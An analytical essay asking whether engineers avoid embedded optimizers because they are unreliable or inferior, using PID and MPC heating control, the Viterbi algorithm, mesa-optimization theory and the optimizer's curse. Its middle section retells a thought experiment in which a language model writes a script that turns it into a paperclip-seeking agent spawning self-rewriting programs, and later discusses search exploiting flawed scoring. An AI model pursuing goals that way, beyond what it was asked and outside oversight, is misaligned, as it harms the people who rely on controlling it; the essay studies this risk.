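# Did engineers avoid building optimizers into their designs because they could not make them reliable, or because optimizers are worse?

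## The argument from engineering practice and the objection to it

An optimizer is a system that searches through options, scores them against an objective, and settles on one that scores well. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about optimizers because a system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal can find ways that nobody intended. Some of them expect optimizers to appear even where nobody asks for one. They argue that if someone asks a powerful enough AI for a good solution to an open-ended problem, the solution will probably contain an optimizer, because good solutions to such problems usually do.

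Human engineering seems to be evidence against the claim that searching for good solutions tends to produce optimizers. Engineers search for good solutions too, and they seldom build optimizers into their designs. The reason is disputed. Optimizers may usually be the worse design, or engineers may have left them out because they could not make them fast or dependable enough, or could not convince anyone that they had. If the second explanation is right, engineers' habits are weak evidence of what a more capable designer would do.

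### Two ways to heat a room

Take a room that should be at 20 °C, with an electric heater and a thermometer. One standard way to run the heater is PID control (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). Write $e(t)$ for the target temperature minus the measured one. The controller sets the heater's power to

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to the accumulated error and so removes the small shortfall that the first term leaves on a cold day. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer picks the gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ once. After that, the controller takes in temperatures and outputs power levels without comparing alternatives.

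Model predictive control (MPC) does compare them. Divide time into steps of an hour and give the controller a rough model of the room, in which $a$ stands for how leaky the walls are and $b$ for how much a unit of power warms the air:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + a\,(T^{\text{out}}_k - T_k) + b\,u_k$$

Every hour the controller looks $N$ hours ahead and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Bigl( w_{k+1}\,(T_{k+1}-20)^2 + c_k\,u_k \Bigr) \quad \text{subject to the model and } 0 \le u_k \le u_{\max}$$

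where $w$ is how much comfort matters at a given hour and $c$ is the price of power. The answer is a whole schedule of heater settings. The controller applies only the first, $u_0$, then measures the temperature again and solves the problem afresh an hour later.

The two methods behave differently on a cold morning. Suppose nobody uses the room before seven, the room is at 16 °C, and the heater can add about two degrees an hour. A PID controller whose target switches to 20 °C at seven starts heating at seven, and the room stays below 20 °C until nine at the earliest. If comfort has enough weight in its objective, an MPC controller with a six-hour horizon starts heating at around five, although nobody programmed a starting time.

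The MPC solver is an embedded optimizer, a component that searches, while the finished system runs, for an option that scores well on an objective. This is called run-time search. The PID controller is a fixed rule, which maps inputs to outputs without searching. The engineer can still use search to design a fixed rule. She might try ten thousand combinations of gains in a simulator and install the best, which is design-time optimization because the search ends before the heater is in use. She could even solve the MPC problem in advance for every combination of hour, indoor temperature and outdoor conditions, and install a table of the answers. The table would be a fixed rule, though it would heat the room much as MPC does.

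So we can't tell from behavior alone whether something is an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it runs no search, even though a designer optimized it to keep water in.

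Other writers draw the line differently. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski separates selection, which tries many options and keeps one, from control, which must steer along a single path through the world. A thermostat controls without selecting, while a chess program controls by selecting among moves. Demski thinks search inside the controller is the best known way to build a very powerful one. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint looks at whole systems instead, and counts any that return to a small set of target states after a disturbance. The room with the PID heater qualifies, because its temperature recovers after someone opens and closes a window. The claim about AI solutions is mostly about search, so the narrower sense of optimization is the relevant one here.

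### The script that gets paperclips

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues for the claim through a story. The AI in it is a text predictor with about as little agency as its builder could give it. It has no wants and no memory between runs, and each pass through the network amounts to perhaps ten seconds of human thought. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model outputs a suggestion to buy them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model outputs a short script that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code it returns.

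The model can produce this script without a hidden goal. Training made it good at giving good answers. It had learned that language models exist and can write small programs, and a loop around such a model is a good answer to the question. The user, who has read some AI safety, does not run the script. Veedrac imagines that if the user had run it, the program might have crashed, ordered a great many paperclips, or grown into a tree of programs that rewrite and coordinate one another.

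The script as first written does not strictly meet the definition above, because it runs every idea instead of comparing them. Veedrac calls it an agent anyway, because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. Selection begins later in the story, when one branch of programs starts keeping its results in a database and shuts the others down. As printed, the script would do little, because it misspells the variable that should carry each idea into the second query. The story is also a thought experiment, and Veedrac chose the model's reply.

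An older argument, in Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014), reaches a similar conclusion without the story. Suppose someone asks a "tool AI", which only proposes plans, for the best plan given the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be by far the most capable. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, or to do something more roundabout that has the same effect.

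Researchers disagree about how far this generalizes. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation, the alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that most plans that would cure cancer involve something that pursues goals and gathers resources. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that the same argument is plainly wrong if "win a chess game against a grandmaster" replaces the cancer cure, so it must start to hold at some level of difficulty that nobody has specified. Another commenter answered that chess programs do search through moves and evaluate the consequences. Both replies seem right, because a chess program contains an embedded optimizer but gathers no resources.

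### Bridges, compilers and buses

Comments under Armstrong's post gave a short version of the reply from engineering, which is that people have plenty of experience with tools that never became agents, such as hammers, digital watches and compilers. Engineers do a great deal of calculation to design a suspension bridge, but nothing in the finished bridge compares alternatives. The shape of a cam determines when an engine's valves open. Most software follows branches that somebody wrote. Some systems do compare alternatives, such as route planners, or the part of a database that compares several ways of running a query and picks the one estimated to use the fewest resources, but they are a small part of what engineers have made.

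The reply is persuasive because engineers themselves search for good designs. If most good solutions to hard problems contained optimizers, engineers should come across optimizers often.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that optimizing a product for a task constrains it. A race car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers, because abilities that the task does not need add to the cost, and a cost-sensitive designer removes them. On this view, stronger optimization of AI systems for bounded tasks should yield more narrowly focused products, with no spare capacity for plans of their own. Even the design of a complicated system divides into bounded jobs, such as generating candidates and testing them, and no component has to pursue an open-ended aim.

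This is a good argument against off-task abilities but a weaker one against search. One of Drexler's own examples of a focused product is an efficient path planner, and planning a path normally means searching for one.

### A filtered record

Call the designs that engineers have deployed the engineering record. The objection is that this record is not a sample of good designs. It is a sample of designs that were good, that somebody could build at the time, and that got past whoever had to approve them. Treating every deployed design as a good one, the relation is

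$$\text{odds}(\text{optimizer} \mid \text{deployed}) = \text{odds}(\text{optimizer} \mid \text{good}) \times \frac{P(\text{built and approved} \mid \text{good, optimizer})}{P(\text{built and approved} \mid \text{good, no optimizer})}$$

The last factor can have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all good designs contain an optimizer, but those designs are only one-fiftieth as likely as the rest to get built and approved. Then about 2% of deployed designs contain one. The figure would also be about 2% if all good designs were equally likely to get built and approved but only one in fifty contained an optimizer, so we can't tell from a count of deployed designs which case is true.

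The first world fits the inability explanation, that engineers left optimizers out because they could not make them fast or reliable enough, or could not show that they were. The second fits the inferiority explanation, that other designs do the job better even when a reliable optimizer is available. Both can be true of different products, because whether search is worthwhile depends on the task. An MPC controller has to solve its problem before the next step is due, which is easy in an hour and hard in a millisecond, and MPC did spread through industry as computers improved. But the PID heater needs no model of the walls, and having the room warm at seven may not justify the work of getting one.

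If engineers avoided optimizers mainly because they could not make them reliable, optimizers should become more common as engineers become more capable. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues for something like this in AI. It says that agents are more intelligent than tools and better at acting, so people who use only tools will lose out to people who use agents. A more recent page, If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, adds that AI labs are trying to build agents because customers want them. The change could also happen gradually. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more agent-like when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

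On its own, the objection is a bit too convenient, because anyone can explain the absence of any design in any period by saying that engineers could not make it work. It deserves weight only if engineers do adopt optimizers once they can build reliable ones.

### Trust in things nobody understands

Even if engineers can build a reliable optimizer, it still has to satisfy an evaluator (the customer, manager, operator, regulator, or automatic test that decides whether a design gets used). In *Search versus design* (2020), Flint argues that people come to trust an artifact through a story of how it works that is both simple and accurate.

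Flint argues that human designers produce an explanation of an artifact as they build it. They alternate between construction, which gets something to work, and factorization, which rearranges it into parts that can each be described briefly and accurately. A car can be divided into an engine, a transmission and other parts, and each of these can be divided further, with an understandable description at every level. A search process such as neural network training only constructs and evaluates. It doesn't require parts that a person could understand, and since most of the artifacts it could return are tangled, it tends to return a tangled one.

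Flint's main example is sorting. Someone trains a network to sort lists of integers, with unlimited examples and a perfect training signal, and it passes every test. Flint would still not trust it where lives are at risk. The tests only covered lists up to some length and integers up to some size, and without understanding how the network works internally, no one can know what it does beyond those limits. He notes that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, approves a new aircraft based on tests plus the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works. But he expects enormous economic rewards to tempt people into deploying AI systems without such descriptions.

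This argument needs care here because what Flint calls search is mostly design-time optimization. His trained sorting network need not search when it runs. It can be a fixed but opaque rule, where opacity is the degree to which an evaluator cannot tell how a system reaches its outputs. The MPC heater, by contrast, searches every hour, but its objective, model and limits fit on a page. A technician can check a PID output with a pocket calculator, while checking an MPC output means solving the problem again, so MPC is harder to check but still only mildly opaque. Flint's worry applies fully to optimizers that a search process has itself produced, the case that concerns Hubinger and colleagues.

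Opacity is the second half of the question because evaluators may keep rejecting opaque designs even as engineers get better at building things. An aviation regulator can do this fairly easily, since no rival airline may fly the unapproved plane either. A firm that rejects an opaque but better product loses business to competitors that adopt it. So it matters a great deal whether evaluators keep rejecting opaque designs when their competitors accept them.

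The conflict may be milder than it sounds, for two reasons. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Flint discusses, argues that interpretable models can replace most black boxes with little or no loss of accuracy. She reasons that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model, and that people can probably understand at least one of the many that are nearly as good. If she is right, an evaluator who insists on transparency gives up little accuracy. Drexler argues that evaluators can often do without knowing how an opaque component works, because they can control what information and resources it receives and watch what passes between components. That would give them less reason to insist on transparency.

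### Narrow solvers and open-ended agents

The heater's optimizer chooses among power settings over the next six hours. It cannot choose to buy a second heater or persuade the occupant to wear a sweater, and its model of the world contains only temperatures. The AI systems that worry people are very different. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes its description of them from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who lists three properties: advanced capability at tasks that bring real power, such as research or strategy; agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives; and strategic awareness, roughly an accurate grasp of what gaining or losing power would lead to. An MPC controller has a very limited form of agentic planning and lacks the other two properties. Hubinger and colleagues likewise single out optimizers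 whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world.

Veedrac's script shows that the openness can come from the options. Its goal, paperclips by tomorrow, is as narrow as the heater's, but its options are any code that a language model can write.

Evidence about narrow solvers therefore bears on only part of the claim. If engineers adopt narrow solvers as soon as they work, that supports the idea that good solutions often contain search. It does not show that good solutions search over everything a system could do in the world, and it is compatible with the arrangement Drexler favors in *The Open Agency Model*, where AI systems carry out bounded tasks with limits on time and budget. If engineers reject narrow solvers even when they work, the claim loses some support, but perhaps less than it seems, because a heater faces so few situations that somebody can work out the answers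 in advance and put them in a table. Nobody can do that for problems like curing cancer, which are the ones where people expect AI to use an optimizer.

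## What inability and inferiority each predict

An engineer who says she could not use an optimizer may mean that it was too slow, that it failed too often, or that nobody could prove it would not fail. A faster chip helps with slowness but does little to satisfy a regulator who wants that proof.

### Three ways to be unable

The heater's controller has an hour to solve its problem, but it may have to run on a very weak chip. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *Industry engagement with control research* that several makers of digital thermostats were still putting 8-bit microprocessors in some products in 2012. Embedded processors are often several generations behind desktop ones, partly because certifying a chip for safety-critical work takes so long, so the demand for proof causes some of the slowness.

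An optimizer can also meet its deadline and return a bad answer. The heating problem is convex, so a schedule that no small change can improve is also the best schedule overall. Most machines are nonlinear, and their control problems are usually not convex. Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, explain that finding the true optimum of such a problem takes too long for real-time control. Practitioners settle for a local solution, or for the solution to a simplified linear version of the problem. Unlike a PID controller, a solver can also fail because no plan satisfies all the limits.

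Most solvers cap the number of iterations, which can help them meet a deadline. *EIQP* (2025), a paper on solvers for this kind of problem, calls the cap "cheating" because it does not guarantee the quality of the answer. MPC often needs extra iterations right after a sudden disturbance, so the cap is most likely to stop the solver early when a good answer matters most.

*Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) lists two requirements for using MPC in production: a low average solving time, and a worst case shorter than the interval between control steps. It treats certifying the worst case as the more critical requirement. Much of the standard software is based on a method by Mehrotra that is very fast in practice. But according to *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025), nobody has proved a limit on how many iterations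 the method takes, and on some examples it may never reach an answer.

Sometimes the only obstacle left to using an optimizer is the lack of proof that it is reliable. Onboard optimizers worked and were fast enough to guide landings of SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Blue Origin's New Shepard. But by the time Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020) wrote *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, they could point out that such software still lacked the qualification that civil aircraft and crewed rockets require.

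### The rival explanations

The engineer's choice can be written as an inequality. She should replace a fixed rule with an optimizer when

$$G > M + C + pL + A + S$$

Here $G$ is how much better the optimizer's decisions are than those of the best fixed rule. $M$ is the cost of building a model and keeping it accurate, and $C$ is the cost of enough computing power. $p$ is the added chance of a failure, and $L$ is the loss if one happens. $A$ is the extra cost of assuring the evaluator, and $S$ is the cost of switching from whatever is already installed.

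If the inability explanation is right, computing ($C$), unreliability ($pL$) or assurance ($A$) kept optimizers out, and adoption should rise as those terms shrink. If the inferiority explanation is right, $G$ is smaller than $M$, so the optimizer would be the worse choice even if those three terms were zero. The two explanations overlap a little, because a more capable engineer may also build models more cheaply.

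Two more explanations compete with these. One is that most problems are too simple to need search, which makes $G$ close to zero. Flint's sorting example in *Search versus design* fits this explanation, since textbooks already contain good sorting methods. He also took notes on his own work every ten minutes for about five hours while he wrote a small tool for setting up cloud projects. He was struck by how little the work resembled optimization, and felt he was mostly following recipes he already knew. He suspected that a harder algorithmic task might have gone differently. This is one person's impression of his own thinking, but a lot of engineering probably feels like that, and a product built from known recipes has little need for run-time search.

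Simplicity is a separate explanation from inferiority. If fixed rules dominate only because most problems are easy, optimizers could still appear in solutions to hard, open-ended problems, as some people expect. That expectation is undermined only if fixed rules also win on the hard problems.

The remaining explanation is habit and installed equipment. Samad and colleagues say that engineers in industry rarely get to design a system from scratch. Aircraft, process plants and power stations can run for decades, and a new controller has to compete with a traditional one that people have tuned for years. If $S$ is the main obstacle, optimizers should appear in new plants and new kinds of product well before they appear in old ones.

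### A passing inability or a lasting defect?

If optimizers are harder to verify than fixed rules, that fact fits both explanations. Someone who favors inability will say that better tools will remove the difficulty, while someone who favors inferiority will say that a component nobody can verify is a worse component. It therefore matters whether $A$ shrinks.

Engineers have worked for years on making optimizers reliable. *Credible Autocoding of Convex Optimization Algorithms* (2014) attached proofs to the code of an optimization algorithm. More recently, Wu and colleagues tested a solver with a proved limit on its iterations in a simulation where a controller had to steer a wave. Each solve involved 40 variables. The new solver averaged 29 iterations and 0.66 milliseconds, while their earlier certified solver needed 202 iterations and 3.4 milliseconds.

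The improvement is smaller than it looks, though, because an engineer who needs a guarantee has to leave time for the worst case. The paper's results table lists the new solver's proved worst case as 271 iterations, but putting the same settings into the formula in its theorem gives 343. At the measured time per iteration, even 271 iterations would take about 6 milliseconds, which is longer than the old solver took, so the guarantee got somewhat worse although the average got much better. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the usual iteration count and the bound to a conservative proof, so a tighter proof might close some of it.

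Sambharya and colleagues instead use a computer to check a given controller before deployment, when there is no deadline. They search over starting states, and over every answer the controller might return there, for the worst outcome. For one nonlinear system, they showed that any local solution is also the best one, up to a tiny numerical tolerance, from every starting state in a given square and with horizons of 15 to 35 steps. An optimizer also has an explicit objective, so a verifier can measure how far its answer is from the best possible. They note that this can't be done for a neural-network controller, because it has no underlying optimization problem.

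The case for a lasting defect starts with what proof costs. Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose a slow algorithm, the ellipsoid method, because they could prove things about it down to the level of code. The method begins with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the best answer. At each step it cuts the ellipsoid through the center, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half. With $n$ variables, the volume shrinks at every step by at least the factor

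$$e^{-1/(2(n+1))}$$

so an engineer can work out in advance how many steps are enough. But with 40 variables the guaranteed shrinkage is only about 1.2% a step. Halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction could take around 2,300 steps. A fixed rule like PID needs no such argument, because it does the same few operations every time.

The successes are also on small problems. All the systems that Sambharya and colleagues tested have two state variables. For an inverted pendulum under the simplified linear controller, they could guarantee stability with a planning horizon of three, four or five steps, but not six. They left open how to verify that a controller solving the full nonlinear problem will always have a feasible plan.

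A deeper worry is that search finds the mistakes in whatever scores the options. Suppose an evaluator scores equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The top-scoring option will be overrated by about 1.5 on average with ten options, 2.5 with a hundred, and 3.2 with a thousand. If some options are terrible but hard to score, a wider search is more likely to land on one of them. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a LessWrong forum post, applies this to AI, and its author expects no scoring rule to hold up against an agent that searches all possible plans. In the post's discussion, the author adds that open-ended domains are worse because more can happen in them and there are so many more plans.

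One commenter replied that an AI that doesn't search for the best plan will lose in fair competition to one that does. The author thought this was backwards, because an unrestricted search spends effort preventing its own candidate plans from exploiting flaws in its scoring, while a sensible planner rules out most plans without examining them. The commenter asked whether that was still maximizing, only over fewer plans. The author thought that was the wrong description, and claimed to consider at most three plans in most planning sessions. So the dispute is partly about what to call restricted search. If the author's worry about exploited scoring is right, it applies to wide, powerful search, and hardly at all to a heater with a few power settings.

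One could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the effort needed to assure an optimizer with the effort needed to assure a fixed rule that performs equally well. Equal performance matters because a fixed rule that matches MPC may be an enormous table or a neural network, which is also hard to verify. If the ratio of the first effort to the second falls toward one as tools improve, engineers were only temporarily unable to make optimizers reliable. If the ratio stays high, or grows with the size of the problem, the difficulty is a lasting defect of optimizers.

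For small convex problems, it seems more likely that engineers avoided optimizers because they could not yet make them reliable. For open-ended search, the stronger explanation seems to be that optimizers are worse, at least until somebody finds a way to bound their scoring errors. Even if that is right, the unbounded errors matter only to evaluators who insist on proof. Buyers who don't need proof will choose the product that performs better.

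### Seven predictions

The explanations make different predictions about what engineers and other designers do:

| Prediction | If engineers were unable | If optimizers are inferior |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Adoption rises after optimizers get faster or more reliable | Adoption stays low after such gains |
| Retention | Users keep an optimizer once it works | Users try one and return to a fixed rule |
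| Stakes | Optimizers appear first where failure is cheap | The cost of failure makes little difference |
| Approver | A method spreads under lenient evaluators and stalls under strict ones | It does badly under both |
| Stated reasons | Engineers complain of slowness, failures or certification | Engineers say the simpler design works as well or better |
| Head-to-head results | A reliable optimizer beats the best fixed rule | The fixed rule wins, or ties and costs less |
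| Designers that need no trust | Evolution, training and automated program search often produce run-time search | They seldom produce it |

The history of the Viterbi algorithm shows what a test of timing involves. The algorithm is an embedded optimizer because it searches the possible messages for the one that most probably produced a garbled signal. The number of possible messages grows exponentially with length, so there are soon too many to check one by one. Instead, the algorithm moves along the signal and keeps only the best path to each state the encoder could be in. When it reaches the end, it has the best path overall.

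In his 1967 paper, Andrew Viterbi called the algorithm impractical because it needed too much storage. The engineer Forney admits in *The Viterbi Algorithm* that as late as 1970 he expected a rival method to become the standard for general use. But in 1968–69 Jerry Heller had simulated small versions and found that one with only 64 states gave a gain of about 6 decibels, roughly equivalent to quadrupling the transmitter's power. An early prototype filled a rack, and a fairly cheap chip followed. Engineers adopted the algorithm after the hardware improved, as the inability explanation predicts. But Heller had found that a small version was good enough, so part of the inability was a mistaken belief that the algorithm had to be large to be useful.

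Timing can be misleading in other ways. Faster computers also improve fixed rules, because they let engineers do more optimization at design time. Where equipment lasts for decades, ten years of flat adoption is weak evidence.

When engineers stop using an optimizer, it matters what they replace it with. Forney expected other iterative decoding methods to displace the Viterbi algorithm in many of its main uses, which is different from engineers going back to a fixed rule. A plant may also drop a working controller because the one person who understood its model left. That is some evidence of inferiority, since needing upkeep is a real disadvantage, but it isn't evidence that the controller made poor decisions.

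Expensive failures and large gains often go together, so a fair test of the effect of stakes would compare jobs where an optimizer has about the same amount to offer. The cost of a failure also depends on whether somebody can step in and fix things. A chemical reactor may produce tens of millions of dollars' worth of product a year, which, as Samad and colleagues note, easily pays for an engineer on site to adjust the controller. A car or an implanted medical device may exist in hundreds of thousands of copies, and changing its controller means a recall.

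The same problem affects comparisons between approvers. Samad and colleagues say that commercial aircraft still fly with PID loops, at least partly because of certification, while MPC runs in refineries and paper mills. But the control problems differ too, because engineers can usually treat a refinery's processes as linear and cannot do that with flight. The best comparison would be the same method doing the same job under two approvers. The prediction can also be made more specific. The 2014 autocoding paper notes that DO-178C, a guidance document for aviation software, and its supplement DO-333 advocate formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software. If lack of proof is the real obstacle, aviation should start to adopt optimizers when proofs arrive, and faster chips alone should change little.

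The reasons engineers give are probably the weakest evidence. An engineer who says "We could not certify it" may have spent two years trying and failing, or may be repeating what a colleague said. The statement also fits both readings of the verification problem.

Head-to-head tests measure $G$ fairly directly but leave out assurance and switching. They are most useful when they cover a range of difficulty. If an optimizer and a fixed rule tie on easy tasks but the optimizer does better on hard ones, that supports the simplicity explanation. If the fixed rule keeps outperforming the optimizer as tasks get harder, that is strong evidence for inferiority.

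Design processes that don't require a guarantee of reliability, such as natural selection, remove $A$ altogether. But natural selection still faces limits on energy and speed, and it may fail to find a good optimizer even if one exists. So we learn more when a search process produces run-time search than when it doesn't.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence. The posterior odds are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio for each observation, which is the observation's probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The example below covers one industry, and all its numbers are invented. It starts with even odds between inability and inferiority and leaves out the other explanations.

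| Observation | Probability if inability | Probability if inferiority | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rose after solvers got faster | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Users kept their optimizers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| A well-tuned fixed rule tied the optimizer in a trial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1/2 |

If the observations are independent given each explanation, then

$$\frac{1}{1} \times 4 \times 3 \times \frac{1}{2} = 6$$

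The odds are 6 to 1 for inability, or a probability of about 86%.

Now suppose that adoption and retention share a cause. A vendor started a sales campaign just as solvers got faster, and its contracts included years of maintenance. Plants that bought the optimizer would mostly have kept it under either explanation. Say the probability that they keep it, given that adoption rose, is 0.90 if inability is right and 0.75 if inferiority is right. The ratio for retention is then 1.2 instead of 3:

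$$\frac{1}{1} \times 4 \times 1.2 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2.4$$

The probability falls to about 71%. The users did nothing different in the two calculations. The first one counted the vendor's influence twice.

This is likely to happen with real evidence too. A strict certification rule could both keep optimizers out of an industry and lead its engineers to name certification as the reason. Treating the absence of optimizers and the engineers' explanation as independent observations would overstate the case for inability.

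### What the engineering record leaves out

The calculation also assumes that we see a fair sample of what engineers tried. Biased samples are a well-known problem in management research. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that people who study existing companies mostly see survivors, and so form false beliefs about what works. For example, the researcher Denrell explains in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2004) that risky strategies tend to end in either great success or disaster, so anyone who looks only at successes will conclude that risky strategies work.

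Something similar could easily happen with optimizers. If an engineer spends six months on an MPC controller, then gives up and installs PID, nobody who inspects the plant can tell that she tried, or whether she stopped because the solver kept failing or because the controller worked but wasn't worth the trouble. The optimizers that were deployed will look better than the average attempt. So the record can make optimizers seem both less often tried and more successful than they were.

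Successes are also undercounted. Samad and colleagues know of successful products whose makers never publicized the advanced controllers inside them, sometimes to protect confidential information. Other optimizers are widely used but rarely recognized as optimizers. Viterbi decoders work by searching, and according to Forney, about a billion cellphones contained them in the mid-2000s.

The answer also depends on what one counts. Samad and colleagues estimate that there are about 13 billion mobile phones, each with half a dozen or more essential control loops. That makes some 80 billion loops, far more than in all the world's refineries. They also describe a control system for ethylene plants in which 15 to 30 MPC controllers work under another optimizer that sets targets for the whole plant, but such a plant would add almost nothing to a count of artifacts.

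In a hypothetical factory, 1,000 valves each have their own PID loop, and one MPC controller coordinates them. About 0.1% of the factory's controllers are optimizers, but if coordinating the valves is its only hard problem, an optimizer handles all of its hard problems. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant because the claim about AI concerns hard, open-ended problems. For the same reason, the billions of hammers and digital watches in the world provide very little evidence about that claim.

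When counting hard problems, we can't define "hard" as "needs search", because then optimizers would win by definition. We have to measure difficulty some other way, e.g. by how many decisions interact, or by how many situations the designer would have to work out in advance.

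## Theory of when run-time search beats a fixed rule

A designer with limited effort can spend it deciding what the product should do in each situation, or building a component that will decide at run time. Hubinger and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this choice. The designer in their model is a machine-learning training process, but the arithmetic applies equally well to an engineer.

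### A budget for optimization

The model measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates still in play, so ten bits are enough to pick one policy out of about a thousand. The designer has $P$ bits to spend, and the product will face $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a component that searches with a power of $x$ bits in every situation costs the designer $f(x)$ bits. The rest of the budget goes into tuning, which the designer has to spread over all the situations. Each situation then gets

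$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. The search term isn't divided by $N$ because the component starts searching only once it knows which situation it is in.

Suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = 50x$. If the designer puts everything into search, $x$ is 200, and if she puts in nothing, she has a fixed rule.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, fixed rule | Bits per situation, full search |
|---|---|---|
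| 10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200 |

The total equals $10{,}000/N + x(1 - 50/N)$, so search increases it only when $N$ is above 50. More generally, one more bit of search uses $f'(x)$ bits of design effort, which would otherwise have added $f'(x)/N$ bits to each situation. The extra bit therefore increases the total when $f'(x) < N$.

If the number of bits needed for search grows linearly with its strength, the best design is always all search or none. A mixture can do better if each increase in strength takes more bits than the last. With $f(x) = x^2/4$ and $N = 50$, full search still gives 200 bits, as does no search, but the best choice is $x = 100$. This uses 2,500 bits and leaves 150 bits of tuning per situation, for a total of 250. The Go and chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss are mixtures of this kind, with learned heuristics guiding a hand-coded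 tree search.

A different problem arises when search needs a lot of design work before it functions at all. Suppose the designer must use 5,000 bits before the component can search, and then 25 bits for each bit of search power. Full search again gives 200 bits. At $N = 1{,}000$ that is twenty times better than the fixed rule, but the first 5,000 bits only lower the total from 10 to 5. A process that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help would never reach full search. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability, and think it could stop training methods from finding an optimizer that would perform very well. Human engineers have less trouble with it, since they can decide to write a solver before any part of it is useful.

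### Which assumptions matter

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. If 1,000 situations fall into 20 groups and one policy is right for each whole group, the effective $N$ is 20. A fixed rule then gets 500 bits per situation and easily beats full search. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single prediction policy. Adding tasks of that kind makes design-time optimization more worthwhile, contrary to the model's prediction.

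The model also assumes that a searcher is equally hard to build however varied the situations are. Another commenter thought this was plainly false, because a practical search needs knowledge of its domain. Many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have special structure, but someone has to build that structure into the search. One of the post's authors conceded that the difficulty varies, but said the model only requires it to be roughly independent of how varied the situations are.

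In the extreme case, the searcher needs separate knowledge for each situation, so $f(x) = cNx$ for some constant $c$, and the total becomes $P/N + x(1-c)$. Whether search beats a fixed rule then depends only on $c$, and having more situations doesn't favor search. For the heater in the first section, the original assumption is about right, because one solver and one model of the room work for every morning. It would be wrong for a robot that needed a new model for each kitchen it entered.

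Finally, the designer in the model cares about the worst-served situation. Suppose instead that she cares about the average, and that ten of the 1,000 situations make up 95% of cases. She can use her whole budget on those ten, for an average of 950 bits, and leave nothing for the other 990. That is sensible if the rare situations are harmless or a person can take over when they occur.

### Time and noisy scores

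The model assumes that running a search component takes no computing power. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that limited computing power must cap $x$, and the cap can be low. A brute-force search that checks a billion candidates a second gets about 20 bits in a millisecond and only 42 in an hour. To do much better, a search has to rule out huge numbers of candidates at once, as a solver does when it follows the slope of a convex problem downhill. With a cap of 20 bits, search still helps whenever $N$ is above 50, but at $N = 1{,}000$ each situation gets 29 bits instead of 200.

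The model also treats every bit of search as a real improvement, although a search can only compare estimates. The tendency to overrate the winner, described in the previous section, is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

A short calculation confirms the earlier overestimates of about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten equally good options and 3.2 for the best of a thousand. If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one normally distributed error is below $z$, the chance that all $n$ errors are below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^n$. Setting this to one half gives the median error of the option that looks best, which is 1.50 for ten options and 3.20 for a thousand. The averages are slightly higher, at 1.54 and 3.24. Going from ten options to a thousand therefore only about doubles the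 overestimate if the errors are normal.

The curse also weakens when the options' true values differ. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are equally good, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation mistake, so the curse weakens more slowly than it first seemed.

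If all the estimates are equally noisy and the designer has no other information, the top-scoring option is still the best choice, even though its score is inflated. But when some estimates are much noisier than others, the top-scoring option is often just the one that nobody understands well. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and pulls harder on the noisier ones.

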